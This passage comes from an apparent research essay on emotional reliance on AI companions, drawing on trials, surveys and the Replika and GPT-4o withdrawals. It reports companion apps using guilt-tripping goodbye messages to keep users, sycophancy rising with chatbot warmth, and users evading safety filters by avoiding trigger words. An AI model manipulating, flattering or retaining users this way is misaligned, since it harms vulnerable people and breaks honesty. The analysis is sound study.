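They also claim that seeking comfort is path dependent, because people learn from a good experience that AI can comfort them, and this changes where they go next time. Like Cheong and colleagues, they expect people who are used to a chatbot to find other people more of an effort.

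### Five minutes with a stranger

Shi and colleagues tested the mechanism in two experiments. They asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. They then assigned partners at random, regardless of that choice. Each person had a five-minute text conversation, knowing whether their partner was an AI or a human. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger to discuss a future emotional experience with.

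Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers rightly take this as evidence of path dependence, but the ratchet depends on how much of the gap comes from talking to an AI. Judging roughly from the group sizes in the paper, about 68% of the people who talked to an AI had chosen one beforehand, as had about 62% of those who talked to a person. Talking to an AI therefore raised the share by only two or three points, while talking to a person lowered it by almost 17.

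The questions before and after were worded a little differently, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Even so, most of the gap seems to come from people who had wanted an AI, got a stranger, and found the stranger better than they had feared. Before talking, participants expected other people to be far more judgemental than AI. Afterwards, they rated their human partners as much less judgemental than they had expected. Here, experience weakened the preference for AI instead of entrenching it. If five minutes with a stranger can do this, the preference is not very hard to reverse, at least in its early stages.

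People who had hoped to talk to a human reported less emotional support from the strangers than they had anticipated. The AI got better ratings than the human partners mainly from people who had chosen it. The researchers used a language model to score the AI's replies and found them equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference lay in how people received the replies.

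A stranger is also a weak comparison, because most people in distress would think first of a friend, a partner or a parent, who knows them better but is more awkward to disappoint. We can't tell from the experiments how AI would compare with them.

### Wanting it more, liking it less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a friendly chatbot has this effect.

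They needed to control exactly how friendly the chatbot was. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer before it replies. Using about 16,000 pairs of warm and businesslike replies, the researchers trained an extra list of numbers, *v*, that made warm replies more likely when they added it at a particular layer. The altered model replaces its own numbers at that layer, *h*, with *h* + λ*v*, where λ controls how warm the chatbot is. At +1 the chatbot joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was the ordinary Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. The researchers also made versions at +0.5 and −0.5. Users could have talked the chatbot out of a simpler written instruction to be friendly, but such requests had little effect with the extra numbers in place.

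In the main trial, 2,026 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal matters, and others discussed British politics. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

How much people liked the AI and how much they wanted it diverged over time. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only four points. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by. Yet they reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness rose faster with the warm versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect that loss rather than a growing need.

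The researchers also measured behavior by letting participants spend some of their own time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44% did so, compared with 28% in the single-conversation trial. But overall, participants were no more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones, and some may have been curious how a very formal chatbot would respond.

People who had talked to the warm versions were also about six points keener to seek AI companionship in future, and those who had discussed emotional topics were about seven points keener. These findings are the trial's most direct evidence that confiding in AI leads to more of it. But a single warm conversation had no detectable effect on such intentions a month later. The shift in Shi's experiments may not have lasted either, since those researchers asked about the future within minutes of the conversation.

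Kirk and colleagues also grouped individuals by how their ratings changed. For 23.4%, wanting the chatbot rose while liking it fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency forming. A larger group, 44.8%, came to like and want the chatbot more, and most of the rest did not come to want it more. The 23.4% includes people who had cold chatbots. For every 20 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, only about one more showed the pattern, which implies that roughly a fifth of those with cold versions showed it too. Warm chatbots that discussed emotional topics made a bigger difference, with one extra person in 12 showing the pattern compared with cold chatbots that discussed politics.

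None of this did people much good or harm. Warm versions improved mood for a while, but after a month they had no discernible effect on emotional health or social connection. People who discussed their feelings ended up in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The political group seems to have improved while the emotional group stayed the same, so the researchers think the emotional group missed out on benefits they might have gained by spending the time differently.

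This is better evidence for self-reinforcing demand than anything in the domestication studies or the workshop. But the trial fixed how much people used the chatbot, so nobody could stop when they enjoyed it less. Outside an experiment, some of those who wanted it more but liked it less would presumably have gradually stopped using it.

### Loneliness as cause and effect

Zhang and colleagues studied 1,131 users of Character.AI for a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. Companions may have made isolated people feel worse, or people may have confided more when they felt worse for some other reason. A man whose marriage is ending, for example, is likely to be unhappy, short of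 company and in need of someone to talk to, and a correlation cannot separate his reasons for using Character.AI from its effect on him.

Following the same people over time gives a partial answer. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four countries. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, participants answered up to four surveys about how often they used chatbots for social purposes and how isolated they felt. Increased use predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted later use, but use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later.

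A self-reinforcing cycle would require both that loneliness leads people to use chatbots and that using chatbots makes them lonelier. The study found evidence of each effect, but on different measures. The broader measure is probably more trustworthy, and it supports the less alarming interpretation that people turn to chatbots because they already lack company.

Some experiments have found benefits instead. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research led by De Freitas, in which 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. That research found that AI companions could relieve loneliness, mainly because users felt heard. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot felt better afterwards than people who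 wrote about the same topics in a journal.

The result depends a good deal on what the chatbot is compared with. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports a trial in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness over time more than chatting with a highly supportive AI did. In a newsletter summary, Metko attributes the work to Li and colleagues and writes that AI was still useful for an immediate lift in mood. A chatbot may well help more than a journal on a bad evening but less than a person over several weeks.

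Quick relief gives people a reason to come back, so these benefits are weaker evidence against the ratchet than they might seem. They are still a reason not to treat every return as a sign of a problem. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concluded that research had established neither true attachment to AI companions nor a distinct addiction to them. People in Kirk's trial reported sadness when their conversations ended, which resembles attachment, but a sadness rating is far from enough to show that they had formed the kind of bond they have with a parent or partner.

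### What the suppliers add

Researchers controlled how the chatbots behaved in these trials, but companies control commercial chatbots and usually have an interest in longer use. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own chatbot at a relationship-seeking dose of +0.27. In the trial, attachment and demand for future companionship peaked at about +0.5. People were somewhat put off at +1, so a company that wanted attachment would have good reason to keep its chatbot's warmth below that level.

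This could happen without any company planning it. Developers commonly train models on people's reactions to single conversations, where warmth appeals most. Testing models over a month instead of an afternoon would favour less warm ones.

Flattery seems to increase with warmth. As the researchers raised the dose from −1.5 to +1.5, scores on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 37% to 89%. In the ChatGPT trial, Shi and colleagues report that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose AI afterwards. But people who share more feelings give the chatbot more to validate, so this correlation does not show which came first.

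The case for limiting a chatbot's memory is currently weaker than the case for limiting its warmth. Shi and colleagues argue that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations builds familiarity, and they want regulators to cap its memory in emotional conversations. But when Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some chatbots access to earlier conversations, this had no effect on most of their measures, even though 84% of the people with such a chatbot noticed that it was personalised. A month may be too short for shared history to have much effect.

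Attempts to keep users are clearest when users try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues had a language model play the user on popular companion apps, exchange a few messages and then say goodbye, 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the companion replied with a message that appealed to the user's emotions. Some messages tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at something interesting the user would miss, such as a selfie the companion had just taken.

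In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The messages also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app and complain about it, so companies gain time in the app but risk losing users. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps already have long sessions but lose many of their users over time. This fits poorly with the idea that confiding in AI steadily leads to more of it, which would predict that people who had used a companion for a year would find it hardest to leave. However, some may have left for another companion.

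A supplier could also try to reduce how much people confide in its chatbot. Shi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could encourage people to talk to someone they know when a conversation becomes emotional, though they did not test this. Their finding about strangers gives some reason to hope this would work if people followed the advice.

### What would show a ratchet in a whole society

If confiding in AI leads to more of it, the same people should move from occasional to weekly to daily use and seldom move back. An increase in the number of people using AI for comfort would not be enough to show this. Kirk and colleagues found that a third of their British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. If the third became a half while the other two figures barely moved, more people would be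 using AI this way, but few more would be doing so regularly. To detect a move toward heavier use, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and record whom they actually confided in.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) includes a survey on whether ChatGPT had increased or decreased users' desire to interact with other people, and whether they would be upset to lose access to it. AI companies could put the same questions to the same users every year and match their answers with records of their use. This would be far more informative than another count of how many people have ever tried ChatGPT.

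Even steady growth in use would not show that people were unable to cut back. The month-long trials can't show this either, because researchers took the last measurements as the daily conversations ended. A better test would be to pay a random half of a group of heavy users to stop for two months, then track their use after the payments ended. When Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did something similar with phones, people kept using them less after the payments stopped. If companion users quickly returned to their old habits, and had found their friends no easier to talk to during the break, the ratchet view would have much stronger support than it has now.

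To show a collective trap, in which human company grows scarcer even for people who don't use companions, researchers would need to find that socialising fell faster where more people confided in AI, including among those who did not. An overall fall in socialising would not be enough, because the decline in the American time diaries covers a decade, and chatbots became popular only near the end of it.

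## Replika and GPT-4o: when a companion is changed or withdrawn

Nobody has yet paid heavy users of AI companions to stop using them for two months, but companies have sometimes changed or withdrawn a companion while people were relying on it. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety concerns or outside rules led to 15 of them, commercial or organisational reasons to 11, and ordinary product development to five, with one event counted twice.

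Users' reactions when a companion is changed or withdrawn give some idea of how established it had become in their lives, since people seldom mourn something they hardly use. Some of these cases also test whether a company can impose restraint on users who have not asked for it. Replika in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026 are the best documented cases.

### Replika loses a feature

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (Rocha, 2025) recounts that a member of the authority's board had posed as an 11-year-old and asked his Replika about sex. The chatbot played along until a request for payment appeared.

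Soon afterwards, users in other countries found that their Replikas would no longer take part in erotic role-play. Luka had not warned them, and it had spent the previous months advertising the feature so heavily that many users complained.

In late March the company partly reversed the change by letting people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. Newer users could not. The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* describes the role-play as "briefly censored", which is fair only for the earlier users.

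Rocha studied a Replika community on Reddit with 79,000 members, where people mourned the change and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. They mostly blamed the company, Luka, rather than their Replikas. When an affectionate conversation suddenly turned formal, they recognised a company script and told one another which words triggered it. One user asked the others not to scold their Replikas for these "nanny messages".

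The filter was a deliberate limit, and these users expected each other to help get round it, so their norm worked against self-limitation. Rocha does not count how many tried, and people who accepted the change or deleted the app had less reason to post.

### A product that keeps changing

*The quasi-domestication of social chatbots*, by Neff and Nagy, uses domestication theory to explain what happened next. They studied posts in a popular Reddit community and concluded that users developed "re-domestication" strategies to come to terms with the changed Replika. They call Replika a quasi-domesticated object because users constantly have to find new ways to fit it back into their lives.

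Replika users could spend a year settling into a routine and then have to start again because of an update. Rocha describes some of the ways they adapted. Users learned to avoid trigger words, and one reassured her Replika that the filtered messages were not its fault.

Users of other AI companions also report this problem, including when no update has been announced. *My Boyfriend is AI*, the study of a Reddit community mentioned earlier, found that 22% of the discussions about models concerned a companion's personality drifting even though the model version had supposedly stayed the same.

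Replika was "quasi-domesticated" in the sense that users had made it part of their daily lives but could not control what it would be like the next day. The effort they made to restore it, which included learning to work around the company's filters, suggests that it was more than a novelty to them.

### Shopping with a chatbot that might be conscious

*Wild dreams and small routines* (Depounti and Natale, 2025) draws on interviews conducted in late 2023 with 20 women, aged 22 to 61, who all opened Replika at least once a day. One texted her Replika from a shop aisle when she couldn't find paneer, and it suggested tofu. Another told hers that she was going to mop the floor, and it proposed upbeat music and a "mopping party". A third had started using the app after foot surgery, when she was bored and had run out of things to watch on Netflix.

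Some of the same women thought their Replika might be conscious or a new species. One liked her Replika's sense of humour. When she asked whether it wanted to take over the world, it replied that it would not do so until 2026 and that nothing would happen to her because she was its wife.

Depounti and Natale explain this mixture with theorist Peppino Ortoleva's idea of a "low-intensity myth", a story that connects ordinary life to large questions without requiring firm belief. They compare it to a newspaper horoscope, which people can read every morning without considering themselves believers in astrology. Users found the shopping more interesting because the companion might have a mind, and shopping also made that possibility feel normal to them.

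Luka tried to discourage such beliefs by updating Replika to say that it was an AI and had no feelings, with mixed results. One woman who had used it daily during the pandemic concluded that it had once had emotions but had lost them to censorship, and was now "just an AI". Another said her Replika had suffered when Luka added the filters. She suspected that the company was forbidding it to express what it felt, so the disclaimer gave her a new reason to believe it had feelings.

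These women had adapted thoroughly to Replika, but their accounts describe little that limited their reliance on it. One talked to hers in the morning and again after work, because they "both work during the day". Her job restricted when she used it, but no one expected her to use it less. Luka encouraged daily visits by rewarding users who logged in seven days in a row, and two long-term users prioritized collecting the rewards.

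Depounti and Natale's interviews show that a companion can become an ordinary part of daily life without people using it less. The interviews cannot establish how often Replika users limit themselves, because Depounti and Natale recruited keen users and did not set out to study restraint.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Some users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying customers.

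GPT-4o's return lasted about six months. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

OpenAI presented the August switch mainly as an upgrade, and Do and colleagues class it as product development rather than a safety measure. But OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April because it made the model too flattering, and Wu notes that the company also listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The upgrade could therefore feel like a restriction to people who valued GPT-4o's warmth.

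### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI had begun to treat emotional reliance as a problem before the protests. On 4 August 2025, it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it introduced reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. Users can dismiss a reminder and keep talking, so the reminders don't enforce a limit on use.

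That October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to roughly 1.2 million people. The estimate covered patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, so it doesn't measure how many people rely on ChatGPT emotionally. Someone who talks to it about her worries every evening and also has a happy marriage may well rely on it, but she would probably not be counted.

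In the same month, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to say that they should support users' ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. This applied even to users who regarded the model as a companion. Anthropic took a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, but should also help that person find support elsewhere and consider whether they would, on reflection, endorse their reliance.

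Both companies asked their models to act more like a considerate friend, who listens and also asks whether you have talked to someone close to you, such as a sister. Neither asked them to refuse comfort or to stop after an hour. The aim is sensible, but a statement of intended behavior isn't evidence that the models follow it or that users take the advice.

OpenAI imposed a firmer limit in September 2025, when ChatGPT began switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user had chosen. In March 2026, OpenAI abandoned its announced plan for an "adult mode", which would have allowed mature content for adults who verified their age. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports that concerns about AI companionship, such as excessive attachment, were part of the reason.

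### Grief after an update

Julian De Freitas led a study of both disruptions for *Nature Human Behaviour*. His team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit communities for Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after each update. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing such loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

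The figures are shares of posts, not users, and people who are upset have more to write about. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit attracts heavy users and that his team measured language rather than diagnosing anyone. The rise is still large, and it is hard to explain if people regarded the chatbots merely as software. De Freitas does not consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself, but he thinks it leaves people open to harm from whatever the company does next.

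Do and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 19 disruptions, using about seven million Reddit posts and comments. They compared language in the two weeks after each disruption with a prediction based on the previous three months. They also tracked communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for unrelated changes in mood. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose as soon as the disruptions began.

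These results probably overstate how badly people react to a typical change. Except when users lost access to a companion altogether, the researchers included an event only if users were already known to have reacted badly to it, which excluded updates that everybody accepted.

### Were users resisting a limit or mourning a loss?

The protests could mean that people will reject limits that others impose on their companions. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. On this reading, any company that tries to reduce emotional reliance will face strong opposition from its most reliant users.

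Alternatively, people may have objected to losing something without notice or choice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) attributes the August backlash to the short lead time and the compulsory switch. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 beforehand, but announcing a new model doesn't tell people that the old one is about to disappear. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their sense of loss, especially among people who were more attached.

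OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before withdrawing GPT-4o for the second time, but this did not reconcile protesters to the loss. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the February retirement. If the lack of warning had been the main grievance the first time, the second protest should have been milder. The comparison is not clean, because notice also gave people time to organise, and by then they had a hashtag and one earlier victory.

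In 42% of the posts with a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o, and in 46% they wanted it to explain itself or take responsibility. Only 12% were requests for a fairer transition, which includes both longer notice and better replacements.

Resistance to safety limits was also a minority demand. About 21% of the posts with demands objected to interventions in the model's behaviour, such as switching sensitive conversations to another model. Those posts were much more likely to argue that the substitutes were inferior than to appeal to users' rights. Complaining that a substitute is worse does not necessarily mean opposing all restrictions on ChatGPT.

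Not every protester was attached to GPT-4o as a companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found signs of attachment in 27% of 1,482 posts and signs of practical dependence, such as work built around the model, in 13%. Some posts showed both, and about two-thirds showed neither. In Wu's larger collection, the most common type of reason was trust and the relationship with the model, but it appeared in only 37% of the posts that gave a reason.

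Wu's figures need some caution because the posts came from 6,270 accounts, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and people who did not mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, and the checks on its accuracy are still preliminary.

Both readings are partly right, but the main complaint seems to have been the loss itself. Do and colleagues found that reactions were worse when a change removed something that had supported the relationship, and when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations. They do not single out lack of notice as a factor.

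However, a limit on an existing relationship is usually also a loss. The researchers judged that all five events in which companies narrowed what users could say or do with a companion also interrupted the relationship. It is therefore hard to tell whether established users are reacting to the limit or to the loss, because they experience a new rule as losing part of what they had.

A limit on companions would be gentler if it applied only to new users, who have less to lose because they have not yet formed the relationship. Luka compromised this way in March 2023, when it returned the old version to existing users and kept the restriction for newcomers. This approach does nothing, though, for existing users who would be better off relying on their companion less. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) suggests building companions around an eventual ending, so that users practise skills they can take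 into relationships with other people. Users who expect a companion to be temporary might also cope better when it ends.

### Where the users went

In the Replika and GPT-4o cases, the companies had more power over emotional reliance than parents had over television viewing or husbands had over telephone use. They could detect and restrict emotional conversations that a family would never see. Governments could also put pressure on the companies, as Italy did in 2025 when it fined Luka, Replika's developer, €5 million after an investigation.

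The people close to a user had much less influence. Lee and colleagues surveyed 43 people who had, or had once had, a close relationship with a chatbot and asked what had shaped it. Respondents ranked themselves first, followed by the companion, the AI company and their online community. Friends, family and others in their social circle, some of whom might object to the relationship, came last. The sample is small and consists of committed users, but a self-limiting norm would most need to reach people like them.

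One reason is that the relatives were harmed little. Even when a company changed or withdrew a companion, it was mainly the user who was distressed. Some users' partners did object, however. One participant's husband had asked her to end her relationship with an AI, and she told him that it did not lessen her feelings for him.

The companies had mixed motives. Luka had advertised the intimacy it later removed, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Both had reason to fear regulators and bad publicity. A company that sets a limit because of risks to itself can lift it when its view of those risks changes, as Luka did for existing Replika users within two months.

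Nobody has published figures on how much these users talked to AI before and after the changes, but the best evidence suggests that they continued. Lee and colleagues combined their survey with 13 interviews and nearly 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, and found that disruptions "rarely ended relationships". People rewrote their instructions to ChatGPT, avoided phrases that triggered its safety responses, and kept documents recording a companion's history and personality so they could restore it. Some moved their companion to Claude or to Grok, a chatbot that several participants thought had fewer restrictions. A few preferred GPT-5, including one who said their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

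The researchers recruited from communities for people with AI companions, so they were likely to miss anyone who gave up and left. Some of the Replika users who threatened to cancel presumably did, and may not have switched to another companion. OpenAI could find out what happened to GPT-4o's users by comparing how often the same people had emotional conversations with ChatGPT before and after February 2026, though someone who had moved to Claude would look the same as someone who had stopped.

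## Stigma, secrecy and the limits that users and families set themselves

Lee and colleagues asked people what had shaped their relationship with a chatbot, and friends and relatives came last, though not everyone approves of such relationships. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, most Americans said they could not imagine having an AI partner, and most Britons saw at least some harm in sexual or romantic chat with an AI behind a partner's back. But many users tell nobody, which lets them avoid disapproval.

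### Opinions of AI friendship and romance

Verasight's *Nearly all Americans are unlikely to consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) reports that 88% of 1,000 American adults were "not likely at all" to consider an AI partner. This is weak evidence of a norm, because someone with no wish to date a chatbot may not mind if a neighbour does. A Pew question about other people comes closer to measuring a norm. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39% of Americans thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, 19% thought they did more to help, and about four in ten took neither side.

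YouGov has asked Americans several questions more than once. The 2026 figures below come from its *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*. The October figures come from its *Do you think you could ever form a deep emotional bond* (2025) and *Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship* (2025).

| American adults | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
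| Very concerned that AI will worsen mental health problems | 35% (June) | 43% |
| The same, under-30s only | 29% (June) | 45% |
| Comfortable with an AI therapist, under-30s only | 23% (August) | 37% |
| Definitely could not form a deep emotional bond with a chatbot | 61% (October) | 59% |
| Definitely could not have a romance with a chatbot | 81% (October) | 78% |

The changes in the last two rows are within the margin of error, so there is no sign that people's openness to a bond with a chatbot changed over those six months. Adults under 30 became more worried about AI and mental health, but also more comfortable with the idea of an AI therapist. Each 2026 survey had about 1,100 respondents, so the figures for under-30s probably come from only a couple of hundred people. Some of them may also think that AI is dangerous only for others. Still, under the corrective view, concern should make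 people more cautious, and in this age group it rose along with comfort.

Opinion of AI companions varies widely by age and country. YouGov surveyed 9,912 people in six economies for Star X Gen, a Tokyo media company. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports that 48% of those aged 18 to 24 thought "AI intimacy companions" would make people happier over the next decade by giving emotional support, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over. Asked about deeper connection and sexual well-being, half of Indonesians expected an improvement, compared with 34% of people in Hong Kong, 24% in Japan, 20% in the United States, 15% in Germany and 9% in Britain.

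The category included sex dolls as well as chatbots, which may have put off some people who would not object to a chatbot. Many Britons may also have been judging something they hardly knew. Quinn's *Could AI Replace Human Friendship?* cites a YouGov survey in which only about 14% of British adults were familiar with the idea of AI companions.

### Whether an AI romance counts as cheating

YouGov's *How many Britons say they have ever cheated on a partner?* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,882 Britons, in which 30% said that romantic or sexual conversations with a chatbot were cheating. Another 41% said they were not cheating but not harmless either, and 10% saw no harm in them. Respondents judged flirting with a person about as severely, with 26% calling it cheating and 50% calling it not cheating but not harmless. More of them (47%) said it was cheating to engage directly with sexual content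 creators on sites such as OnlyFans. Among women, 38% considered sexual or romantic chat with an AI to be cheating, compared with 22% of men.

In an American poll by Talker Research, 24% of respondents thought flirting with AI was cheating. Younger people were more likely to think so, and more than a third of Generation Z called romance with an AI a dealbreaker. Vantage Point Dallas Counseling's *Artificial Romance*, a weaker source, likewise reports that people over 60 were more likely to say an intimate relationship with an AI was not cheating.

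The generation most hopeful about AI companions is also the strictest about them. But young Britons were also stricter about ordinary flirting, which 45% of under-30s called cheating, so their answers may have more to do with fidelity than with AI. Both attitudes would be consistent with a rule that single people may have AI romances but people with partners may not. Such a rule would limit who has these relationships, but not how much single people rely on them.

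### What users tell other people

Many people with partners already hide their use of AI companions, as if it broke a rule. Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Soulmates*, surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Of those who regularly used an AI romantic companion, 30% said their partner knew nothing about it and another 25% said their partner was only somewhat or mostly aware. For 69%, it was at least somewhat important that their partner not learn the full extent of their use.

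Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Judging by the figures, about 45% had a partner who was fully aware, yet users whose partners knew estimated that, on average, those partners were aware of only 37% of their use. Perhaps "fully aware" meant knowing about the companion but not about every conversation. The two institutes behind the report exist to promote marriage and family life, and they call AI romance "counterfeit", but the secrecy figures come from the users' own answers.

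People hide other kinds of AI use too. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* reports that 9% of Americans, and 18% of those under 30, had hidden from a partner or relative how much they used AI. These could include students who hide from their parents that they use AI to write essays.

Interviews show more clearly what people fear. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were, or had been, in a romance with an AI, and 12 of them also completed a diary of its key moments. One man said the worst part was being unable to tell anyone, because "they will say that you are crazy". Another had many artist friends who strongly opposed AI, so he told them he did not use it. He said he hated the lie because he was honest about everything else. A woman who had discovered Character.AI through a TikTok video later watched videos mocking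 people like her and began to wonder whether what she was doing was all right.

Some users had good reason to keep quiet about their companions. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 long-term users in November 2025. One had posted a screenshot of a conversation with a companion and deleted it within two hours. By then strangers had called the user psychotic, and the user also described receiving death and rape threats. Another participant, a therapist, was called "double-crazy" by their own support group.

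AI romance is widely visible in China. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language community devoted to it, cites 70 million views for social media posts on the subject. Even so, several of the 25 users recruited for *The fragility of AI companionship* (Zhang and Xie, 2026), mostly through the Chinese platform RedNote, worried that their attachment was shameful or unhealthy. One asked himself why he was chatting with GPT when he clearly had friends.

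Zhang and Xie say these relationships exist in a "normative vacuum". The phrase is more accurate about the rules inside a relationship than about outsiders' views. Participants were unsure whether someone could properly have both a human partner and an AI one, or whether an AI owed them loyalty. During a role-played date, one woman's companion chatted happily with another character, and she was hurt but did not know what she was entitled to expect. The phrase is too strong for outsiders' views, since participants knew quite well that other people disapproved.

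### Does stigma reduce use or hide it?

It did both for the man with the artist friends. He stopped talking to his companion because he was ashamed, but he felt lonely without it and went back. He then had a habit that he could not give up and had to hide.

The interviews contain much more evidence of people hiding their use than of people stopping, but researchers who recruit from companion communities mostly meet people whom stigma did not stop. Anyone who was curious about Replika but never downloaded it for fear of seeming pathetic would not be in these studies. Willoughby and colleagues found that another 20% to 30% of their sample had tried an AI romantic companion without becoming regular users. Embarrassment may have put some of them off, though others may have been bored.

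My tentative reading is that stigma may keep some people from starting to use an AI companion, while those who are already attached to one seem more likely to stop talking about it than to quit. To test this, researchers would need to ask people how much disapproval they expected and then follow their use over several years.

They would also need a way to count people who lie in surveys. One method is to give half the respondents a list of four harmless statements and the other half the same list plus "I have had a romance with a chatbot". Each person says only how many statements are true. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates how common such romances are, and comparing that estimate with answers to a direct question would show how many people conceal them.

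Users who cannot talk about a companion at home can find other users to talk to online. Members of the community that Pang and colleagues studied exchange instructions for shaping a companion's personality, celebrate relationship milestones and help one another understand updates. Eom and colleagues argue that stigma makes users more dependent on the platforms and on fellow users by cutting them off from open discussion that might help them judge their own habits. This is plausible, but the researchers recruited from online communities, so they could not compare members with users who had never joined one.

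### Limits that users set themselves

Several users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed had rules for dealing with a companion. One reminded himself that he was talking to a language model and made sure he could "always put it down". Another grew up on the Grimms' fairy tales, in which anything that promises to solve all your problems is a demon, and so never gave a chatbot a real name. Two others thought of chatbots as "yes men" and asked them for criticism.

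These rules concern what to believe and what to reveal, not how long to talk, so a person could follow them all and still talk to a companion every evening. They are also private habits, and would become social norms only if other users came to expect them. Some people cut back because of the time it takes. One student told Chen and Hiniker that his companion had kept him from his schoolwork and that he had pulled away, but they list his relationship as ongoing. Another participant's conversations had grown from about two hours a day to the whole day.

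Seven of the 16 had broken up with their companion, but five of them later returned. One went back after about a year because he was lonely. Another could not stay away for more than a few days and compared the experience to taking drugs.

Others drifted away fairly easily once they no longer needed the comfort. A student lost interest in his companion after his exams. A woman who had turned to Character.AI after a breakup began spending more time with friends, and deleted the app about two months later. These cases suggest that having something else to do and someone else to talk to mattered more than willpower. They also count against the idea that reliance can only increase, at least for relationships that had lasted only a few months.

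Most children think they could go a month without AI. In a survey of 9- to 17-year-olds that Zimmermann describes for Common Sense Media, 80% said it would not be hard, but 42% of daily users said it would be tough. The question covered all kinds of AI, so some may have been thinking of help with homework rather than companions. They were also guessing, since nobody had asked them to try it.

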